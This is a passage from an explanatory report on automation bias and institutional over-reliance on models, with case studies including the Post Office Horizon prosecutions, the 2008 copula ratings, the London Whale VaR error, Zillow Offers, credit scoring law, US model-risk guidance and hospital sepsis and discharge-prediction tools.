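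In the second experiment, the same number of patients could be expected to recover in each group, whether or not they took the drug. The average physician still saw about 16 "high" patients take the drug and recover, compared with about eight "low" ones. Anyone who counted these successes would think the drug worked, and worked better for the "high" group. To learn that it was useless, a physician had to withhold it from enough patients to see that they recovered just as often without it. The average physician withheld it from only six or seven "high" patients.

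Physicians who gave the drug to more patients tended to rate it as more effective, especially for the "low" group. This fits the explanation, although physicians who already believed in the drug would also have used it more. The ratings for "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is what someone would answer if they looked only at the patients who got the drug.

These physicians had better feedback than most people who use decision aids. They learned what happened to every patient, including those they didn't treat, whereas a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But using the feedback properly meant keeping eight counts, one for each combination of label, treatment and result.

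As with the trial in Pakistan, we can't tell how much it mattered that the labels came from an AI, because no group saw labels that supposedly came from a person. In earlier experiments, Vinas and colleagues had given much the same task to members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based, and those participants also believed the labels. Any label from an apparently competent source might have the same effect. In the first experiment with physicians, their general attitudes to AI didn't predict how often they used the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought the system was. Attitudes mattered more in the emissions experiment, but its sample was much larger and the participants were not experts.

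### Are real experts at work less gullible?

The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the labels, and they had no reason to suspect that the system was untested. A doctor on a real ward can examine the patient, read the notes and ask a colleague.

Some evidence suggests that automation bias may depend on whether people have expertise and a stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that didn't. Of the ten that found it, five had recruited participants from an online marketplace for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of it. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The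 survey suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

This is a good reason not to apply figures from online experiments directly to hospitals. But the comparison covers only 14 studies, which differed in many other ways. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also experts reading the kind of images used in practice, and even the very experienced ones got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Workplaces also create incentives, some of which discourage people from checking.

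### What organisations reward

Suppose a bank expects a loan officer to decide 40 applications in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The officer can check at most 24 applications and has to accept the algorithm's output for the other 16, however carefully the bank's policy says to review them. Time pressure may also worsen the officer's judgement in the cases they do review. Beck and colleagues cite research finding that people anchor more strongly on AI suggestions when they have less time to decide.

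Many systems also make it easier to agree than to disagree. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, students had to give a reason only if they overrode an alert. Such a rule may help a hospital or bank, because recorded reasons can reveal faults in the model, and a loan officer who has to write one down may be less likely to act on a prejudice. But if acceptance needs no reason, overriding the system takes more work than accepting its output.

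Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would correct fewer mistakes if they had to document and justify each rejection of an AI recommendation. Their results suggest that officers would override recommendations less often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. If so, the bank can't take fewer overrides as proof that the model has improved.

Blame can matter even more than effort. If an officer follows the model and the borrower defaults, the officer can say that the score was good. If the officer overrides the model and the borrower defaults, the decision looks like a personal mistake. Suppose the officer expects one unit of blame for following a wrong output and four units for a wrong override, and writing the justification costs as much as half a unit of blame. If *q* is the probability that the output is wrong, overriding is better for the officer only when

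*q* × 1 > (1 − *q*) × 4 + 0.5,

which gives *q* > 0.9. An officer who is 80% sure that the model is wrong will therefore follow it. With equal blame and no form to fill in, the officer would override whenever *q* was above 50%.

The numbers are invented, but the example shows that people can over-rely on a model without trusting it. The officer may understand its faults and still follow it. More training about those faults would make no difference, because the officer is responding to what happens after a mistake. Making people accountable for bad decisions can therefore reduce over-reliance, while making them accountable only for departing from the system can increase it.

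### Decisions that nobody seems to make

Numbers also often carry more authority in institutions than personal judgement does. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders distrust them, because a calculation seems to leave no room for favouritism. He writes that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which made its cost-benefit calculations more elaborate as powerful opponents challenged its water projects. British actuaries in the 1850s were in a more secure position, so they could tell a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an expert's judgement about whether an insurance company was sound.

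On Porter's account, relying on numbers can be a sign of weakness. A confident profession can ask the public to trust its judgement, but an agency under attack needs something to show its critics. This may explain why scores appeal to employers and lenders. A manager who tells an applicant "your score was too low" is harder to accuse of prejudice than one who says "I had doubts about you".

Limiting favouritism is a good aim, and a fixed rule can protect applicants from a manager's prejudice. But someone still chose what the score would predict and where to set the threshold. Those choices are as open to dispute as the manager's doubts, and the applicant usually can't tell who made them.

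### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office is an extreme example of an organisation that treated a computer's output as authoritative. Thousands of its branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran many of these branches, had to account for any shortfall if a branch had less money than Horizon calculated it should.

Software faults could make a branch's accounts show a shortfall when no money was missing. Suppose a customer deposits £500 in cash and the software records the deposit twice. The branch has £500 more than before, but its accounts show £1,000 more. The subpostmaster appears to have lost or stolen £500, and won't find it by recounting the cash.

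Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon evidence. In the previous 11 years there were only 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The average rose from about eight convictions a year to more than 50.

That increase could have meant that a better accounting system was exposing thefts that had previously gone unnoticed, or that a faulty one was showing shortfalls that did not exist. Either would produce more recorded shortfalls, so someone had to investigate how they arose. The Post Office used Horizon's output, which showed whether a branch's cash matched its electronic records, to decide whether a person had stolen money.

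This would have been unsafe even with a low error rate. If 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, they produce 520,000 sets of accounts a year. Software that shows a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 sets would still produce 52 false shortfalls a year. The Post Office could truthfully have called such software 99.99% reliable and still have prosecuted an innocent person every week.

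### How the law came to trust the computer

English law once required more of computer evidence, as the Ministry of Justice explains in its call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not admit a computer record as evidence of a fact unless somebody showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the record inaccurate because of improper use, and that the computer had been working properly, or at least without any fault that affected the record.

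In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this section without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and from 2000 courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the Law Commission. It then prosecuted subpostmasters under the new rule without having to prove that Horizon was reliable.

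Courts presume that computers were working because it would be slow and expensive to prove this in every case. Computer records now appear in a great many cases, including driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers. But if the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

In effect, subpostmasters were legally required to find the fault in Horizon, although they had the least information about it. A subpostmaster who couldn't explain a shortfall had little chance of doing so, because the evidence of faults lay mainly with Fujitsu and the Post Office, and the Post Office was also the prosecutor. In court, it was easy to show that money was missing, while "the computer must have got it wrong" sounded like an excuse.

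The presumption doesn't fully explain the convictions. The government has blamed them on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which kept postmasters from challenging Horizon effectively. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the computer evidence as known to be flawed. If so, people who knew about the faults and stayed silent were not showing automation bias, though others who had only the figures to go on and took them at face value may have been.

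Computer Weekly reports that the High Court litigation that reached trial in 2018 established that Horizon's errors had caused phantom losses. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed convictions in bulk, without individual appeals. By then, many of those convicted had lived with the consequences for years. Hyde lists imprisonment, bankruptcy, homelessness, family breakdown and suicides. By October 2026, 87% of compensation claims had been settled (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*), and the government had announced an investigation into other software that the Post Office used before Horizon.

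The legal presumption that computers work correctly is still in place, although the Horizon convictions have been overturned. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence on the presumption closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the Ministry was still promising on its web page to summarise the responses "in due course", and it had announced no new rule there. It had suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

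Horizon was accounting software that didn't learn from past cases or estimate anyone's chance of being a thief, so the scandal is not an example of AI going wrong. But it shows that a computer's output can gain enormous authority without the features that make AI persuasive, such as fluent explanations or a reputation for superhuman ability. Horizon produced a figure, and several institutions put the burden of proof on the person who disputed it.

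Predictive models fit the legal presumption even less well. Probable Futures, a research project, argues that the presumption is out of date now that uncertain AI outputs can serve as evidence. An accounting program that records a deposit twice is not working properly, so proof that it was working properly would rule out that mistake. The invented infection model was working as its makers intended when it flagged 95 healthy patients along with 45 ill ones. A court could correctly presume that the model was working and still not know whether a particular patient was ill.

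## What has gone wrong in finance?

Unlike the subpostmasters, who had no way to see inside Horizon, many of the bankers who used the best-known model involved in the 2008 financial crisis did so knowing what was wrong with it.

### Two loans that fail together

A bank can bundle loans into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and sell investors slices of it, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses and pays the most interest. The highest loses money only after defaults have wiped out every tranche below it. The value of each tranche depends on how likely the loans are to fail together.

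Suppose a bundle contains two loans of equal size, each with a 5% chance of default. The lower tranche loses money if at least one loan defaults, and the upper tranche only if both do. If the loans are independent, the chance that both default is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they are perfectly linked, so that one never defaults without the other, it is 5%, twenty times as high.

The average number of defaults is 0.1 whether or not the loans are linked. Linking them only moves risk from the lower tranche, whose chance of a loss falls from 9.75% to 5%, to the upper tranche. So a bank can estimate every borrower's risk perfectly and still be badly wrong about the upper tranche.

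The Gaussian copula covers the cases in between. For each loan, the model draws a number from a bell curve, and the loan defaults if the number is below −1.645, which happens 5% of the time. The correlation between the two numbers, ρ, determines how closely the loans are linked:

P(both default) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A), Φ⁻¹(*p*_B), ρ)

Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the two default probabilities, Φ⁻¹ converts each into its cut-off on the bell curve, and Φ₂ is the chance that both numbers fall below their cut-offs.

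| Correlation ρ | Chance that both loans default |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.71% |
| 0.6 | 1.55% |
| 1 | 5% |

MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* that David Li, the modeller most closely associated with the formula, borrowed the copula from actuarial science. The formula doesn't determine ρ, so its users have to supply a value, and even one that fits ordinary times can fail in a crisis. Shah and Steinhardt explain in *Independence Assumptions (Part 2)* that the model treats extreme events as almost independent. If one of two loans has a once-in-a-thousand result, the chance that the other does too is close to zero in the model, but not in reality.

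### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

In the early 2000s, banks increasingly built CDOs out of mortgages. They bundled subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, and divided the bundle into tranches. Then they combined middling tranches, often rated BBB, from many such bundles into a new bundle, the CDO, which they also divided into tranches.

*A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes how the rating agencies analysed these securities in two stages. One group of analysts rated the mortgage bundles. Another group rated the CDO, using much the same method as for a bundle of company debts. When Standard & Poor's introduced a new rating system in 2001, it set the correlation between two subprime mortgage securities at 0.3, the same as for two companies in one industry. The agencies had little data to estimate this correlation. Their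 default records for subprime securities went back only to the 1990s and covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession.

With such a modest correlation, the model calculated a very low probability that many of the BBB securities in a bundle would fail at once, so most of the bundle could be rated AAA. But all of the securities depended on house prices. When prices fell across the United States, borrowers in every bundle had trouble repaying at the same time.

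Many investment managers could buy only securities with good ratings. Some firms that put CDOs together did no correlation analysis of their own. They could instead download Standard & Poor's software and check that a planned CDO would get the ratings they wanted. In 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at one such firm which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare, because the firm had none. Reliance on the ratings also allowed new CDOs to buy so many middling mortgage tranches that they displaced the traditional buyers, who used to examine the underlying mortgages carefully and might have noticed that the ratings were wrong.

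Citigroup lost $34 billion on mortgage CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

### Did the bankers believe the model?

Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for the crisis in the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, and argued that people largely ignored warnings about it because it was making them so much money. MacKenzie and Spears, who drew on 114 industry interviews, agree with him about the role of money but think he gave the formula too much of the blame. They also found no "model dopes", their term for people who accept whatever a model produces.

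They had interviewed eight modellers before the crisis, and five gave an opinion of the copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, a junior modeller, liked its speed and flexibility but admitted that it underestimated extreme events. Five is a small sample, but hindsight about 2008 can't have influenced their answers.

They complained mainly that the model could match market prices only if they entered a different correlation for each tranche of the same bundle. The correlation was supposed to describe the loans, so it should have been the same for every tranche. A more public warning came in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. On some days afterwards, modellers could find no correlation that reproduced the market's prices. Several hedge funds and some banks lost a lot of money, but modelling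 practices hardly changed.

Bonuses were one reason traders used the same valuation model as everyone else. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for 100 and values it at 95. If the bank's accountants accept that valuation, the bank can book the profit of 5 immediately, and it counts towards the trader's next bonus. If they don't, the bank books 0.5 a year for ten years, by which time the trader has almost certainly left. Accountants and auditors were most likely to accept valuations from the model that everyone else used.

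A trader with a better model would have had trouble using it. Other banks would have kept pricing with the copula, so the trader's protective trades would have looked wrong and might have lost money for years. JPMorgan's modellers developed the standard version, but the bank adopted it internally only a year later, because everyone else was using it. A monthly service also showed each bank how close its valuations were to the average. A result near the average reassured the bank's accountants, but agreement among banks that all use the same formula is weak evidence that the formula is right.

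The people in these interviews mostly worked with company debt, where losses were large but rarely threatened a bank's survival. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs, which these specialists often didn't handle. Some people who built mortgage CDOs tried to exploit the rating model. Two told MacKenzie and Spears that they had run optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding assets that would still produce enough AAA tranches. Assets usually yield more because investors think they are riskier, so the programs were in effect searching for risks that the ratings missed.

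The copula was therefore convenient for many of the people who sold CDOs, while many of the buyers really did rely on the ratings.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan's chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Its positions were so large that other traders called the trader behind them the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report, reconstructs what happened.

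The bank limited the office's risk partly through value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a given small share of days. If a portfolio's one-day VaR at 95% is $100 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one day in 20. VaR doesn't show how much more, so a portfolio that loses $110 million on its bad days can have the same VaR as one that loses $5 billion.

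In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The office's staff thought their VaR model overstated the risk. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, which halved the office's VaR and ended the breach. By the end of March the portfolio had tripled in size.

The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. The bank's own investigation found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation gives 10 / 105, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 / 210, or about 4.8%. The error always halved the result, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. The bank could not establish exactly how much this reduced the VaR, and the new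 model also differed from the old one in other ways.

The bank had plenty of other warnings. The office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. In February a different risk measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed that figure as "garbage". In April the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it returned to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million.

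The spreadsheet error helped to remove a limit that might have restrained the trades, but it did not cause their losses. The office exceeded its limits so often that it might have carried on anyway. Staff questioned results that would have required them to stop but accepted those that let them continue. The bank's model reviewers had approved the new model even though they knew it depended on manual spreadsheets.

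### Why did Zillow pay too much for houses?

Zillow, an American property website, became famous for its automated estimates of home values. In 2018 it began buying homes through a business called Zillow Offers. It made an offer based partly on an algorithm, bought the home for cash, did light repairs and tried to sell it within a few months. Zillow therefore had to forecast the resale price, which is harder than estimating what a home would fetch today.

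In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. The business lost about $881 million that year.

Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow could have blamed the pandemic and adjusted its models, but he thought it naive to assume that nothing so disruptive would happen again. Press reports based on interviews with employees put more of the blame on managers. Earlier in 2021 Zillow had been buying too few homes to meet its targets, so it raised its offers. Former employees said managers had told pricing experts to stop questioning the algorithm. Zillow also had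 trouble finding enough workers to repair the homes, so it held them for longer.

A third explanation is that homeowners know things about their homes that an algorithm doesn't. Suppose the algorithm's offers are $30,000 too low, exactly right or $30,000 too high, each a third of the time. On average the offers are accurate. But if 10% of owners accept the low offers, 40% the accurate ones and 70% the high ones, the average overpayment on the homes the company actually buys is

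(0.10 × −30,000 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.70 × 30,000) / (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.70) = $15,000.

A test on all homes would therefore miss the problem, because owners decide which homes the company gets.

These explanations are compatible, and the published figures don't show how much each one matters. Zillow's rival Opendoor stayed in the business in 2021, which suggests that Zillow's own decisions mattered. But Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022 after the housing market weakened, so Barton was probably right that the forecasts were dangerous to rely on. Whichever explanation matters more, raising the offers made things worse because it used up the margin that would have covered forecasting errors.

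### When a credit score becomes the decision

In consumer credit, a lender's mistake can hurt the applicant, whereas Zillow and JPMorgan mostly bore the losses from their own mistakes. A credit bureau turns payment history into a score, and the lender compares the score with a threshold. A lender that nearly always follows the result has in effect handed over the decision, like the doctor who nearly always follows the infection flag.

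A lender refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The outcome of the case depended on who had made the decision, because the European Union's data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing.

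In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would lack legal protection, because the credit bureau could say that it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. EU data protection law permits such decisions only in certain circumstances, and generally with safeguards such as the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

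The test concerns how lenders use a score in practice, whatever their policies say, so having a loan officer approve each result should make little legal difference if the officer almost always agrees with the score. In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the process had used their data, and that giving them a complex formula would not be enough.

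Lenders are adopting more complicated models. regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025) summarises a report by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The OCC found that some banks were using sophisticated AI models to improve credit decisions, and warned that investing too little in new technology could harm a bank's long-term performance. A more accurate model could help reliable borrowers whom older scores reject, but the lender still won't learn whether the people it turns away would have repaid.

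### One mistake repeated by every lender

If one lender wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can still get a loan from another lender that doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly rejects 10% of reliable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject the same reliable person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three use the same model and threshold, the chance is one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a lender can't detect the difference by checking its own accuracy.

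Real lenders fall between these extremes. They set their own thresholds and often add their own data, but many buy scores from the same few bureaus. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that if competing firms all adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's own method. The result is mathematical and doesn't show how often this happens among lenders.

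The mortgage crisis showed this danger in practice. Banks, insurers and investors relied on ratings with similar assumptions about correlation, so they all lost money at the same time and couldn't easily rescue one another. Regulators now worry about shared suppliers as well. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that growing scrutiny of AI may require banks to pay more attention to their dependence on outside technology providers. Much of that scrutiny concerns cyberattacks and systems that act without human control, which are different problems from banks making similar credit decisions.

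### What supervisors ask of banks

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7, which told banks how to manage the risks of their models. It built its advice around "effective challenge", which means that informed and objective people examine a model critically and can get it changed. They need an incentive to find faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to make the bank act.

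The copula modellers were competent to challenge their model but had little incentive to replace it. SR 11-7 also warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Nine months after it was published, JPMorgan's investment office switched to a VaR model that made its risk look lower, so publishing good guidance was not enough to prevent the problem.

In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge but now describes its requirements as expertise, independence, and the standing to bring about change. Under it, banks should still check whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor it over time.

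Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists what has changed.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is most relevant to | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods generally | Only complex ones, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic |
| Who checks the model | Detailed advice on keeping checkers separate from developers | The quality of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
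| Testing | Detailed advice, including on checking code and analysing overrides | General principles |

The new guidance also states that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

SR 26-2 excludes spreadsheet arithmetic, but it would still cover the spreadsheets in JPMorgan's London Whale case because they carried out a statistical model. Dropping the detailed advice on code and overrides is a greater concern. Checking the code can reveal a formula that divides by a sum instead of an average. Analysing overrides can show whether the staff who reject a model's output are using relevant information that the model lacks.

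The agencies have reasons for asking less. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they wanted to adapt the checks to each bank's size and risks, based on supervisory experience and industry comments. Orrick adds that banks, especially small ones, had been following the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, suggests that SR 11-7 addressed the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. The second risk is real, because an experienced loan officer's hunches can be worse than an imperfect score.

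SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as LLMs, and agentic AI, meaning systems that can take actions on their own. The agencies' stated reason is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models are still covered, including a machine-learning model that calculates a credit score, but an LLM that reads the same application and writes a recommendation is not. Banks have to decide for themselves how to control the LLM, using their general risk management. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

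Critics think this leaves too much to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, accepts that rules for older statistical models fit LLMs badly but objects to removing them without a replacement. It points out that when agents work in sequence, each relying on the last one's output, a mistake can spread before anyone sees it. Examiners may still ask a bank how it challenges these systems, though the guidance doesn't explain how to do so. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general also want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

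The gap has since narrowed somewhat. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions about AI for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI in general. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and covers human review, testing and independent challenge. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the harm they could do, because a simple program that can move money may be more dangerous than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents.

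The OCC's framework distinguishes a person who approves each action in advance from one who watches the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the person watching needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The law firm also points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards, so an examiner can ask who challenges a bank's AI agents, but the framework itself doesn't require the bank to have anyone who does.

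## What has gone wrong, and right, in medicine?

The old model-risk guidance for American banks called for independent review of their models. Hospitals have often skipped this step. Hundreds adopted an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, when most of the evidence that the alarm worked came from the company that sold it.

### An alarm for sepsis

Epic Systems makes the software that many American hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from data already in the record. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't.

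The model was easy to adopt because it ran inside software the hospitals already had. The news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had also offered hospitals incentives of up to $1 million to use its algorithms. In a 2023 survey, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their record software. Only 61% of those hospitals had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients.

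*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's figures. Most of the 843 patients it correctly flagged received antibiotics in time anyway, so an alarm could have made much difference for only 183 of them.

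One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already, so a high score could simply reflect that suspicion. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered. The AUROC was 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to respond, leaving only the period when a warning would have been most valuable.

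Some other hospitals got better results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. Epic objected to the Michigan study, saying that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Hospitals can fine-tune the second version, released in 2022, on their own records.

The new version of the sepsis model is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They set the alarm threshold at each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

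| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for an alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version's AUROC at these sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The new version separated patients with and without sepsis best at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alarms were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also differed widely between sites, and Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37.

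Even with the improved model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in a patient's first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before that result arrived, and the researchers left them out. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it caught only about 42% of all sepsis patients there.

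The test has the same weakness as the invented hospital's records. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so untreated cases don't appear in the results. An alarm could also prompt those orders, and the patient could then count as a case it had correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which makes this less worrying, but all four hospitals had already been using the old model's alarms.

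The researchers did not test whether the new model saves lives, but a small randomised trial of the first version at MetroHealth was encouraging. For about 300 of 598 emergency patients, an alarm appeared in the record and went to a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. A mediocre model may therefore help if a particular person is responsible for responding to it. However, the trial involved only one hospital and can't separate the effect of the model from that of the pharmacist.

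By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### Predicting when a patient will go home

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Many members get it through private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. If they need rehabilitation after leaving hospital, the plan pays for a nursing facility only while they need daily skilled care that they can't practically get elsewhere.

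UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, uses a tool called nH Predict from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with records of about six million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards.

A forecast of how long someone will stay is different from a judgement about how long they need to. Suppose five similar patients stayed 10, 14, 15, 16 and 30 days. The average is 17 days, but an insurer that stopped paying then would cut off the last patient 13 days early. Past stays may also have been short because an insurer stopped paying, in which case the estimate would have the same flaw as the software that used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs.

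The two sides disagree about how UnitedHealth used the estimates. Families of former patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, says in the summary *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the company covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

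UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything about coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the tool to plan for patients' discharge. They can approve further care but can't deny it. The company says doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool.

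The company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. The tool could therefore affect who loses coverage even if doctors make every denial themselves and never consider its output. A patient whose next review is on day 14 can lose coverage a week earlier than one whose next review is on day 21.

### What "90% wrong" means

The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to Potter, the lawsuit bases this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could all have been right or all have been wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an insurer may reverse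 a decision because it has received new documents.

Across Medicare Advantage as a whole, private plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. So the plans reversed about a tenth of all their denials and never reconsidered most of the rest.

Potter, citing STAT's reporting on internal documents, alleges that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projections, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could let one patient stay longer only if others left early. Either way, employees would have had good reason to follow the forecast even when they thought it was wrong.

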